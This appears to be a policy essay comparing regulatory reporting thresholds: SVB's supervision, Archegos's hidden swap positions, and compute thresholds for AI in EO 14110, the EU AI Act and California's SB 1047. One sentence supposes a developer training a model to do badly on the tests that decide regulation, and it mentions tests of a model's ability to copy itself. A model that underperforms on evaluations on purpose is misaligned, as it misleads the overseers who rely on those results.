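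SVB's customers were mainly technology and life sciences companies, many of them start-ups. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed the bank's failure that April. One chapter of the review, *Additional Topics*, puts the bank's assets at $62.4 billion in August 2019, between the old threshold and the new one. Investors then invested heavily in start-ups, which deposited the money at SVB. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the group's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the whole industry. The group's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, and it had about $212 billion when it failed.

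The Federal Reserve worked out which requirements SVB would have faced without the changes of 2018 and 2019.

| Requirement | Under the earlier rules | Under the rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed data for stress tests | From 2018 | From 2021 |
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2020 | 2024 |
| Bank's own liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly, from July 2022 |
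| Liquidity reports to the Fed | Monthly | Monthly, from January 2022 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full requirement, with quarterly publication | None until a reduced version in October 2023 |

Some of these delays came from the higher thresholds and some from long transition periods. The bank would have taken its first Fed stress test more than two years after it crossed the $100 billion threshold.

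### How SVB would have fared under the earlier liquidity rule

The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's high-quality liquid assets with the net amount it would have to pay out during 30 days of severe stress. A bank with $66 billion in liquid assets and $80 billion in net payouts has a ratio of about 83%, below the 100% that the full rule requires. The earlier rule applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposures, and SVB exceeded the second threshold in 2020.

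The Fed estimates that SVB would have fallen short of 100% at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. Its ratio would have been about 91% in December, a shortfall of $8 billion, and 83% in February, a shortfall of $14 billion. But SVB would have met the reduced version of the rule that was due to apply later in 2023. Finadium reports a lower estimate by the Yale Program on Financial Stability, based on the bank's public accounts, of 75% in December, a shortfall of $18 billion. The Fed's estimate is probably more reliable because it is based on the confidential monthly reports that SVB had filed.

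Even if SVB had fully complied with the rule, the required liquid assets would not have covered the run. A $14 billion shortfall at a ratio of 83% implies a requirement of about $80 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and SVB expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

The earlier rule might still have made a run less likely. Customers panicked after SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. With more liquid assets, the bank might not have needed to make that announcement, and a published ratio below 100% might have put pressure on its managers a year earlier. But the Fed notes that SVB might have kept its foreign exposures below $10 billion to avoid the rule.

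The other missing requirements might not have helped much either. SVB had bought long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The earlier capital rule would have counted some of those losses and reduced the bank's main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% it needed to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. The rule would not have counted losses on the bonds SVB had said it would hold to maturity, which made up 78% of its securities. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the Fed's severe stress test scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates on government bonds would fall, so SVB might have passed comfortably. SVB's own annual stress tests, which it no longer had to run after 2018, would have had to include the risks particular to its business.

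### What the supervisors knew

The Fed had received SVB's liquidity reports every month for more than a year before the failure. It could have calculated the full ratio at any time, even though SVB did not have to meet it.

Federal Reserve staff also had plenty of other evidence. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Fed's review, SVB had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed that risk in 2020 and 2021 but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They issued six findings on liquidity in November 2021. In June 2022 an internal Fed report listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital. SVB was on the list, and every bank ranked above it was smaller.

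From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test. This broke a Fed regulation, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of the problem as "operational". According to the Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision, the supervision team told senior officials on 1 December that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. On 14 February 2023 Fed staff briefed the governors on banks with large unrealised losses and used SVB as an example.

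The Fed did not lower any of the bank's ratings until August 2022, and even then it rated liquidity as satisfactory. It began drafting an informal enforcement agreement but had not finished when the bank failed more than seven months later. By then SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed's inspector general also criticised the late downgrade and concluded that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

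One of the Fed's standard measures made SVB look safer than it was. Examiners of banks with less than $100 billion in assets often looked at core deposits as a share of assets. This measure leaves out large fixed-term deposits and brokered deposits, on the assumption that the rest are stable. SVB scored well, but 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to start-ups that shared investors and could all withdraw their money on the same day.

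### The dispute over why they were slow

The April 2023 review blamed the bank's managers first and then its supervisors, but it also blamed the changes of 2018 and 2019. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. They had also hesitated to examine SVB more closely as it approached $100 billion, because senior officials did not want them to "pull forward" the stricter rules. The Fed's scheduled hours for supervising SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. After the bank crossed the threshold, the Fed planned to increase the team from about 8 people to 20, a sudden change that staff called a "cliff effect", and the new team needed time to learn about the bank.

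An outside review reached a different conclusion. Michelle Bowman (2026), who had called for such a review in June 2023, announced its first results in September 2026 in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, the consultants, Starling Advisory Group, found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. They blamed the delays on an old habit of avoiding risk, and found that neither the 2018 framework nor orders from the Fed's former head of supervision had caused them. Yeni Safak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse* describes staff who thought it safer to do nothing than to make a decision that might prove wrong.

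The Fed had some stake in both reviews, since it wrote the first about itself and commissioned the second. When Bowman disclosed the second review in March 2026, she was already attributing the failure to supervision and bank management, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026).

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they apply to different years. The higher threshold explains well why so few people were examining SVB before 2021, when it was growing fastest, but it explains little about 2022, when the bank was above the threshold, had a larger supervision team and was filing monthly reports.

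### A family office with a hedge fund's positions

Archegos was once a hedge fund called Tiger Asia. In 2012 it settled an insider-trading case with the SEC, then returned its outside investors' money and became a family office, a firm that manages one family's wealth. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, describes this history.

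US law exempts family offices from the rules for investment advisers, including the duty to file Form PF, the confidential report on private funds. The exemption makes sense if those rules are meant to protect investors, since a family office has no outside investors, but it does not account for the banks that lose money if the office fails. Archegos grew from $500 million in 2013 to almost $10 billion at the end of 2020. At that size, a hedge fund adviser would have filed the most detailed version of Form PF every quarter.

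Archegos made most of its bets through total return swaps. Suppose a fund expects a company's shares, now at $100, to rise. It signs a swap with a bank on 1 million shares, a notional amount of $100 million, and deposits $20 million as initial margin. If the price rises to $110, the bank pays the fund $10 million, and if it falls to $90, the fund pays the bank $10 million. The bank buys 1 million shares to offset its gains and losses on the swap. The fund can gain or lose as much as an owner of $100 million in shares, though it deposited only $20 million.

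The bank is safe as long as the fund can pay. If the price drops to $73 and the fund defaults, the bank loses $27 million on its shares but keeps the $20 million initial margin, so its net loss is $7 million. With an initial margin of only $7.5 million, it would lose $19.5 million. These numbers are realistic. ESMA cites a Credit Suisse report that the average margin on the swap portfolio fell from 20% to 7.5% in 2019, and two of Archegos's stocks fell by more than 27% on the day it defaulted.

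On 26 March 2021, after several of the stocks it had bet on fell earlier in the week, Archegos could not make the payments its banks demanded. The banks no longer needed the shares they had bought as protection, and prices fell further when they all sold at once. By April, Credit Suisse had reported losses of $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion. ESMA thinks the collapse did not threaten the wider financial system because markets were otherwise calm and the banks had enough capital.

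### What US authorities could see

US investors must disclose a stake of more than 5% in a listed company, but swaps did not count towards the 5%. Archegos did not own the shares behind its swaps, so it did not have to disclose them. The banks owned the shares and had to include them in their own disclosures, such as the quarterly report for large investors.

Anyone could therefore see that banks had bought a lot of these shares, but not that they had bought them for the same client. ESMA cites an estimate, based on the banks' disclosures, that banks held over 20% of three companies linked to Archegos and over 40% of a fourth at the end of 2020. The SEC later alleged that Archegos had exposure to more than half the shares of five companies by the end of March 2021.

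Reports on the swaps themselves would have named the client, but the United States was not yet collecting them when Archegos defaulted in March 2021. The CFTC's swap data repositories were already running, but swaps on a single company's shares fell under the SEC's separate system, which began collecting reports on 8 November 2021.

This delay mattered at least as much as the family-office exemption, because the SEC could have learned about Archegos's positions from its banks even though Archegos was exempt.

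### What European authorities could see

The EU had been collecting such reports for years. Its rules cover every kind of derivative, so whenever Archegos signed a swap with a bank in the EU, the bank had to report it. ESMA used these reports to reconstruct Archegos's positions with eight EU counterparties from six banking groups.

| Information | United States, March 2021 | European Union, March 2021 |
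|---|---|---|
| Regular report on Archegos as a firm | None | None |
| Swaps on a single company's shares | No reports | Every trade with an EU bank |
| Swaps in disclosures of large stakes | Not included | Included in some countries |

The notional amount of Archegos's reported swaps grew by about 180% during 2020. At the end of that year, British banks stopped reporting to the EU, and most of these swaps disappeared from the data. The notional amount of Archegos's swaps with the remaining banks grew by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021.

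ESMA could also see how concentrated the bets were. On 26 February, five stocks made up 80% of what Archegos had bet on rising prices. Its bet on one company, which ESMA calls stock A, began in August 2020 and was 35 times as large by 17 March 2021. The share price rose by 80% in the last month and a half of that period, probably because of Archegos's own demand. A week before the default, the position in stock A was almost twice the number of shares normally traded in a day. Even with incomplete data, an official could have worked out that the banks would struggle to sell the shares quickly.

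This is strong evidence that reports from banks can reveal a client who does not have to report, but weaker evidence that they would have prevented the losses. ESMA already knew which firm to look for and does not say how many other clients had positions that grew as quickly or were as concentrated, so a supervisor watching in February 2021 might have had many such clients to investigate. The reports also showed the size of Archegos's bets but not how much capital it had to cover losses, which is the sort of information Form PF collects.

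Risk officers were sceptical too, according to *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022), a Risk.net article. Only supervisors could see a named firm's positions, so the banks still could not know what Archegos had signed with their competitors. ESMA accepts that this was a problem. A bank can demand extra margin when a client has a large position in one stock, but it will ask for too little if it does not know that the client also has positions in that stock with other banks. In December 2021 the SEC proposed requiring investors to publicly disclose very large positions in these swaps, which would have given banks that information.

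A minimum margin would have protected the banks without anyone having to interpret the data. International rules that regulators were phasing in set a 15% initial margin for swaps on shares under the standard method, which would have ruled out the 7.5% that Credit Suisse accepted. But a 15% margin still allows bets of more than six times a firm's capital, and Archegos's bets were about six times its capital.

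### Separating the causes

The exemption did more to weaken SVB's defences than to hide its problems. Without the changes of 2018 and 2019, SVB would have had to hold more liquid assets, and its supervisors would have started paying close attention sooner. But they would still have needed to act on what they found, and they already had enough information to act in 2022.

Without the family-office exemption, US officials would have known that a firm with nearly $10 billion was borrowing heavily to bet on a few stocks. But a quarterly report for the end of 2020 would have missed the rapid growth that began in mid-January. If the SEC had started collecting swap reports on time, it could have followed that growth as it happened. It is uncertain whether the SEC would have noticed, because European authorities already had part of the same data, and ESMA published its analysis almost 14 months after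 the default.

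## 2023 and 2024: the first thresholds for AI training compute

After Archegos, regulators at least knew what a useful report would have contained, but the officials who began writing reporting duties for AI developers in 2023 had no such guide. They worried about abilities future models might have, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and had no agreed way to measure those abilities even in existing models. They still needed a rule for who had to report, and in both Washington and Brussels they based it on training compute.

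### The case for counting operations

The fullest defences of this choice were published after it was made. Heim and Koessler published theirs in 2024, remarking that governments were relying more and more on compute thresholds though few scholars had examined them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), an article from the Institute for Law & AI, makes a similar case. These works are more useful for judging whether the choice was sensible than for learning what the officials were thinking.

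Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate easily. A test score is less reliable, because researchers have no standard set of tests and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests that determine whether it meets a threshold.

A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, because large training runs use tens of thousands of chips and companies plan them carefully. Test results are not available until the model is finished, or user counts until it is released. An early estimate matters if a government wants to know whether a company is protecting a model from theft during training.

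Because computing is expensive, the threshold also exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, using what they call an optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. At that price and the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier for Meta's chips, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $126 million. Neither estimate includes salaries or earlier experiments. A university department with a few million dollars could not reach either threshold, at least until computing gets cheaper.

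The link between compute and capability is the most important of the claimed advantages and, as Heim and Koessler concede, probably the most disputed. They argue that it makes the threshold hard to dodge. A developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold will get a weaker model with the same methods, whereas a bank customer who splits an $18,000 deposit in two loses nothing.

Cloud companies could also check a developer's compute figure without seeing its data or designs, because they already bill by the chip-hour. A bill for 70 million H100 hours would be strong evidence that a customer had crossed 10^26 operations, but not proof, because the customer might have used the chips to run a finished model for millions of people. Cloud companies can't make this check if a developer owns its data centre.

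Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter. A developer that crossed the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. A few precautions, such as security against theft, could begin at the threshold, and the developer could drop them if the model proved harmless. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position. The claim is modest, because a filter only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Few other measures can do this before a model exists.

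### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). The term covered large, general models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A company could hardly know this about a model before training it, so the order also set numerical thresholds to apply until the department defined its own technical conditions.

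The general threshold was 10^26 operations. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners also had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, if its machines were in one data centre and joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A cluster of that size would need about 100,000 H100 chips, roughly six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about 29 days at 40% of full speed. Officials who received a report on such a cluster would therefore know that its owner could soon cross the model threshold. These reports would not cover every owner who could cross it, because Meta's smaller cluster could also have reached 10^26 operations in about six months.

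Developers had to report on:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from interference;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they were guarding them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the company had to report the results of any tests it had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require companies to run such tests, but Heim and Koessler think it would have encouraged them to, because a company with no results to report would look irresponsible.

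The biological threshold was meant to catch models that are dangerous in one field despite their small size. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether it made sense. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them might include many laboratories, and the quality of the data seems to matter more than the amount of compute. By July 2024 they knew of one model estimated to exceed 10^23. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that officials would find it hard to verify how much of a model's data was biological.

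Under the order, Commerce was also to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This would reveal the customer even if the customer had no duty to report, as with the European banks that had to report their swaps with Archegos.

Biden demanded the reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. He could do this without waiting for Congress, but the next president could withdraw the demand just as quickly, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

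### The proposed reporting calendar

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024).

Companies would notify the bureau by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a large enough cluster within the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop.

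The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. The machines no longer had to be in one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting its chips between two connected sites. But the minimum network speed rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exempt some slower clusters. A separate survey would cover biological models.

The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It noted that all or virtually all existing models fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. That threshold was meant to give notice of the next generation of models.

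Most of the industry comments accepted that companies should report something, unlike much of the opposition to the CFTC's questions about swaps in 1998. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and internet companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports. It calculated that 5,000 hours among 15 companies came to 333 hours each, which its members thought was too low because engineers, testers, lawyers and business forecasters would all have to contribute.

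The Chamber was probably right that the estimate was low, but neither group offered its own. If the bureau's estimate was ten times too low and an hour costs $200, each company would spend about $670,000 a year, which is less than 1% of the cost of a single training run at the threshold. Annual reports would have saved some of that money but provided much less information, because the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold each year.

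CCIA's complaints about security were more persuasive. The law already made the reports confidential, but the bureau proposed using email to receive notifications about some of the world's most valuable software. CCIA also wanted an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests, clearer rules on what counted as a training run and a consistent method of measuring compute.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, agreed that the government needed to know more about the industry but called compute a poor measure of risk. It asked for thresholds based on performance, which would catch an efficient model that used less compute. Such thresholds could be a useful addition but could not replace compute in this rule, because the bureau wanted notice of models that companies had not yet trained. The think tank also pointed out that volunteers in several countries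 may develop an open model together, making it unclear who "owns" the weights and who should file.

Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a group that campaigns for smaller government, asked the bureau to withdraw the rule. It argued that AI was not an emergency and that the Defense Production Act did not give the government this authority. The bureau could cite the act's express power to collect information on industry, and it argued that the armed forces would depend on these models and needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. These grounds reasonably support a survey, but they give weaker support to an indefinite quarterly reporting duty that covers risks to the public as well as military supply.

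Others thought the proposal too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, recommended in *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements* that companies disclose unforeseen behaviour in their systems within a week of discovering it. Quarterly reporting suits plans, which change slowly, better than unexpected behaviour. The bureau did not issue a final rule, so the burden and value of the reports were never tested.

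### The EU AI Act

European negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed his order. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate the developers of general models as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the talks. The compromise gave all of these developers some duties and added more for models with "systemic risk". It borrowed elements from the EU's law on online platforms, which already used a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which services must assess their systemic risks.

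Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if the developer used more than 10^25 operations in total to train it. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

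These duties are much heavier than those in the US order, yet they start at a tenth of the compute. This reverses Heim and Koessler's rule that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. Heim and Koessler still consider the act broadly consistent with their approach, because developers can contest the presumption and detailed codes of practice can limit the most demanding safeguards to the models that need them.

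A developer that contests the presumption must base its argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This is sensible for an opaque activity because the developer has the evidence and must produce it. The argument should also become easier to win for any given model as better models appear, because the legal test compares that model with the most advanced ones.

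The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data and the amount of computing. Heim and Koessler also mention the number of users. For these models, the Commission has to find the evidence itself. The CFTC had a comparable power over exempt energy markets after 2000 but had never used it by mid-2007, so an agency with the power to designate won't necessarily look for candidates.

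The threshold can change without a new law. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend it when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and hardware. But those developments would move the threshold in different directions. Heim and Koessler say that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every nine months. If those trends continued, a threshold that started at 10^25 would move as follows.

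| Purpose of the update | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover only the most advanced models | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Keep the cost of reaching the threshold constant | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Cover every model as capable as the first ones covered | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 |

After three years, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about a thousand. The SEC faced a milder version of this choice in 2020, when it proposed a new threshold for large investors. The AI Act's definition supports the first row, because it refers to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also says that updates should ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". But a model does not become safer because somebody else trains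 a bigger one. If a model trained with 10^25 operations was dangerous enough to regulate in 2024, exempting it later is justified only if people have learned that it is harmless or have adapted to it.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The order gives no reason for its threshold of 10^26, or for the thresholds of 10^23 for biology and 10^20 for clusters, and the White House published no derivation of them elsewhere. The proposed rule of 2024 repeats the 10^26 figure and says only that it exceeded the compute used to train nearly all existing models.

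The number does fit an idea already in circulation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals to start regulation just above the compute of systems already in use, with 10^26 and 10^27 as suggested figures. It puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order. Heim and Koessler give the usual reason for such a threshold, which is that models larger than any yet built may have abilities nobody has seen before. There was some precedent in GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Its early versions could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

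A little more is on record about 10^25. The Commission says that legislators wanted to capture the most advanced models, and that training one at this level cost tens of millions of euros. A TechCrunch report on a Commission briefing in December 2023, reposted as *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, gives the same aim. It adds that, according to the Commission, legislators had not discussed whether the threshold would apply to particular models such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. It is odd to choose a number to capture current models without checking which ones it captures, although technical staff may have checked before the negotiations. The Commission did not publish a calculation showing why the threshold should be 10^25 rather than, say, 3 × 10^25.

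If 10^26 was five times the compute of GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, then GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25. The European threshold was therefore the nearest power of ten below GPT-4's compute, and the American threshold was the nearest one above it. This is an inference from the numbers, but it fits the governments' stated aims. The Europeans wanted to regulate existing leading models, while the Americans wanted advance notice of larger ones.

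Jack Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that the European threshold would require the EU to regulate far more companies than it expected. He thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including Mistral in France. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a developer that such laws would cover, so he had both inside knowledge and an interest in the outcome. Four months later, Heim and Koessler counted one model whose developer had officially reported crossing 10^25, three more that outsiders estimated had done so, and perhaps a handful of others.

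Neither threshold was based on evidence about how harm rises with compute, which nobody had in 2023 for models that did not yet exist. Choosing a power of ten near the frontier was a reasonable way to start collecting reports, but it is a weaker basis for keeping the threshold unchanged or assuming that models below it are safe. The CFTC's first threshold for swap dealers was also rough, but it came with a fixed review date and data from both above and below the threshold. The US order called for regular updates but set no deadline, and its reports would have come almost entirely from above the threshold.

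### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill with the same 10^26 threshold. It went well beyond reporting and would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The legislature narrowed the bill to models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million at prices when training began. Training a covered model further with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

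The cost test was meant to keep the law from covering smaller companies as computing became cheaper. By the earlier estimate of $126 million for 10^26 operations, the two thresholds were close at first. If prices then halved in about two years, a developer could use nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. By Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million, the cost test would have been the harder one to meet from the start. The cost test protects firms with little money, but it also exempts more powerful models each year. Price is also harder for an outsider to check than a count of operations, because large customers negotiate discounts.

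Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and would have applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them.

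Newsom described the two errors that any threshold produces. He is right about small models, but that is a better reason to add another trigger, as Biden's order did for biology, than to have no trigger for large ones. To address his point about settings, Heim and Koessler would put rules for hiring, education and similar uses in separate laws and keep a compute threshold for dangers that come from the model itself.

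His objection is stronger against SB 1047 than it would be against a simple duty to report. The bill would have used size to decide who must adopt costly safeguards, and even defenders of compute thresholds think size is too crude a measure for most such decisions. The veto message proposed no other measurable test. This omission matters because developers need to know before training whether a law applies. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal critique of compute thresholds, accepts that the criteria must be clear and warns that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty.

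## 2024 to 2026: how well training compute tracks capability and risk

Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 raised the question of which capable models a training compute threshold would miss and which harmless ones it would catch. Researchers can partly answer this. They have plenty of data on capability, because people test new models constantly, but they know much less about risk, because the catastrophes that legislators had in mind have not happened. Most of the evidence therefore concerns whether compute predicts what a model can do.

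### Hooker's critique of 2024

Two months before the veto, Sara Hooker argued at greater length against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time, she led the research laboratory of Cohere, which develops language models. Her main evidence was that small models had begun to beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model. Hooker attributed this to cleaner training data and better training methods.

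These examples are comparisons by parameter count, but the thresholds in the laws are in operations. By the usual formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Training a model with 180 billion parameters on 670 billion tokens would take about the same number. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used nearly as much compute, or more.

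Hooker also noted that some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised data, grow with a model's size but already occur far below either legal threshold. She thought researchers were poor at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could tell whether a threshold was in the right place. She complained, too, that no model in use exceeded 10^26 operations and only a handful exceeded 10^25, but this was soon out of date. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the compute used for AI models, reported in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the first model in its database above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

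Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the opposite case. It accepts that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. This argument is compatible with Hooker's examples. A compute threshold can give legislators early warning of new abilities even if some large models are weak, but it can cover every model with a given ability only if capability follows compute closely.

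### How closely capability follows compute

Epoch AI has measured this link indirectly, while trying to estimate the training compute of models whose developers keep it secret. For each standard test, its researchers fitted a curve relating compute to scores, which let them estimate a model's likely compute from its results. They checked the method on models with known compute by leaving some out and estimating their compute from the rest.

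| Model | Actual training compute | Compute estimated from test scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI treats this as estimation error, but it also shows how much capability can vary between models trained with the same compute. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but scored like models above it.

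An average error of 2.2 is small given that the training compute of models in use differs by factors of thousands. Compute distinguishes a model trained with 10^24 operations from one trained with 10^26 quite well, but is unreliable for models within a factor of two or three of the threshold. Compute probably tracks capability less closely than these figures suggest, because Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

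Harmless models above the threshold are harder to identify, because nobody can prove that a model is harmless. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP includes GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023 and long since overtaken. It also includes the video generators Sora, from OpenAI, and Veo 2 and Veo 3, from Google. A video generator can be used to deceive people, but it is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, so most of the duties designed for that danger would be wasted on it.

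### Better algorithms

Even a threshold that is right when a law passes will become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *Beyond FLOPs* describes several, including mixture-of-experts models and Griffin, a design from Google DeepMind that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

Estimates of the overall rate of improvement vary widely. The nine-month halving time cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* means that each year developers get about 2.5 times as much from each operation. Other estimates put the annual gain at 3 times, 6 times or more. Estimates can differ because researchers choose different tests, because some count better data as an algorithmic improvement, and because a technique may save more compute in large models than in small ones.

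The required compute falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log g years, where g is the annual gain. At a gain of 3, that is 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years. The table applies this formula to a model that needs 10^26 operations today.

| Annual gain | Time until 10^25 operations are enough | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 6 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4 × 10^24 |
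| 6 times | 1.3 years | 5 × 10^23 |

President Biden chose the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. A developer who needed that much compute at the time could have reached the same performance with 10^25 by the end of 2025 at the middle rate, or by February 2025 at the fastest. To keep the threshold covering the same abilities, legislators would have had to lower it every year, without knowing whether to divide it by 2.5 or by 6.

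The leading developers benefit from better algorithms too, and they are using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, that is equivalent to using about fifteen times as much compute each year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, while the models just below it become more capable but fall further behind the leaders.

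*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) points out that the best kind of threshold depends on where the risk comes from. The drift is a serious problem if the risk comes from a model's absolute abilities. A model that trails the leaders matters less if the risk comes from being ahead of everyone else, for example because defenders have not yet seen the new abilities.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

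Developers now often follow pre-training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers produce many "reasoning" models this way, which work through a problem at length before answering.

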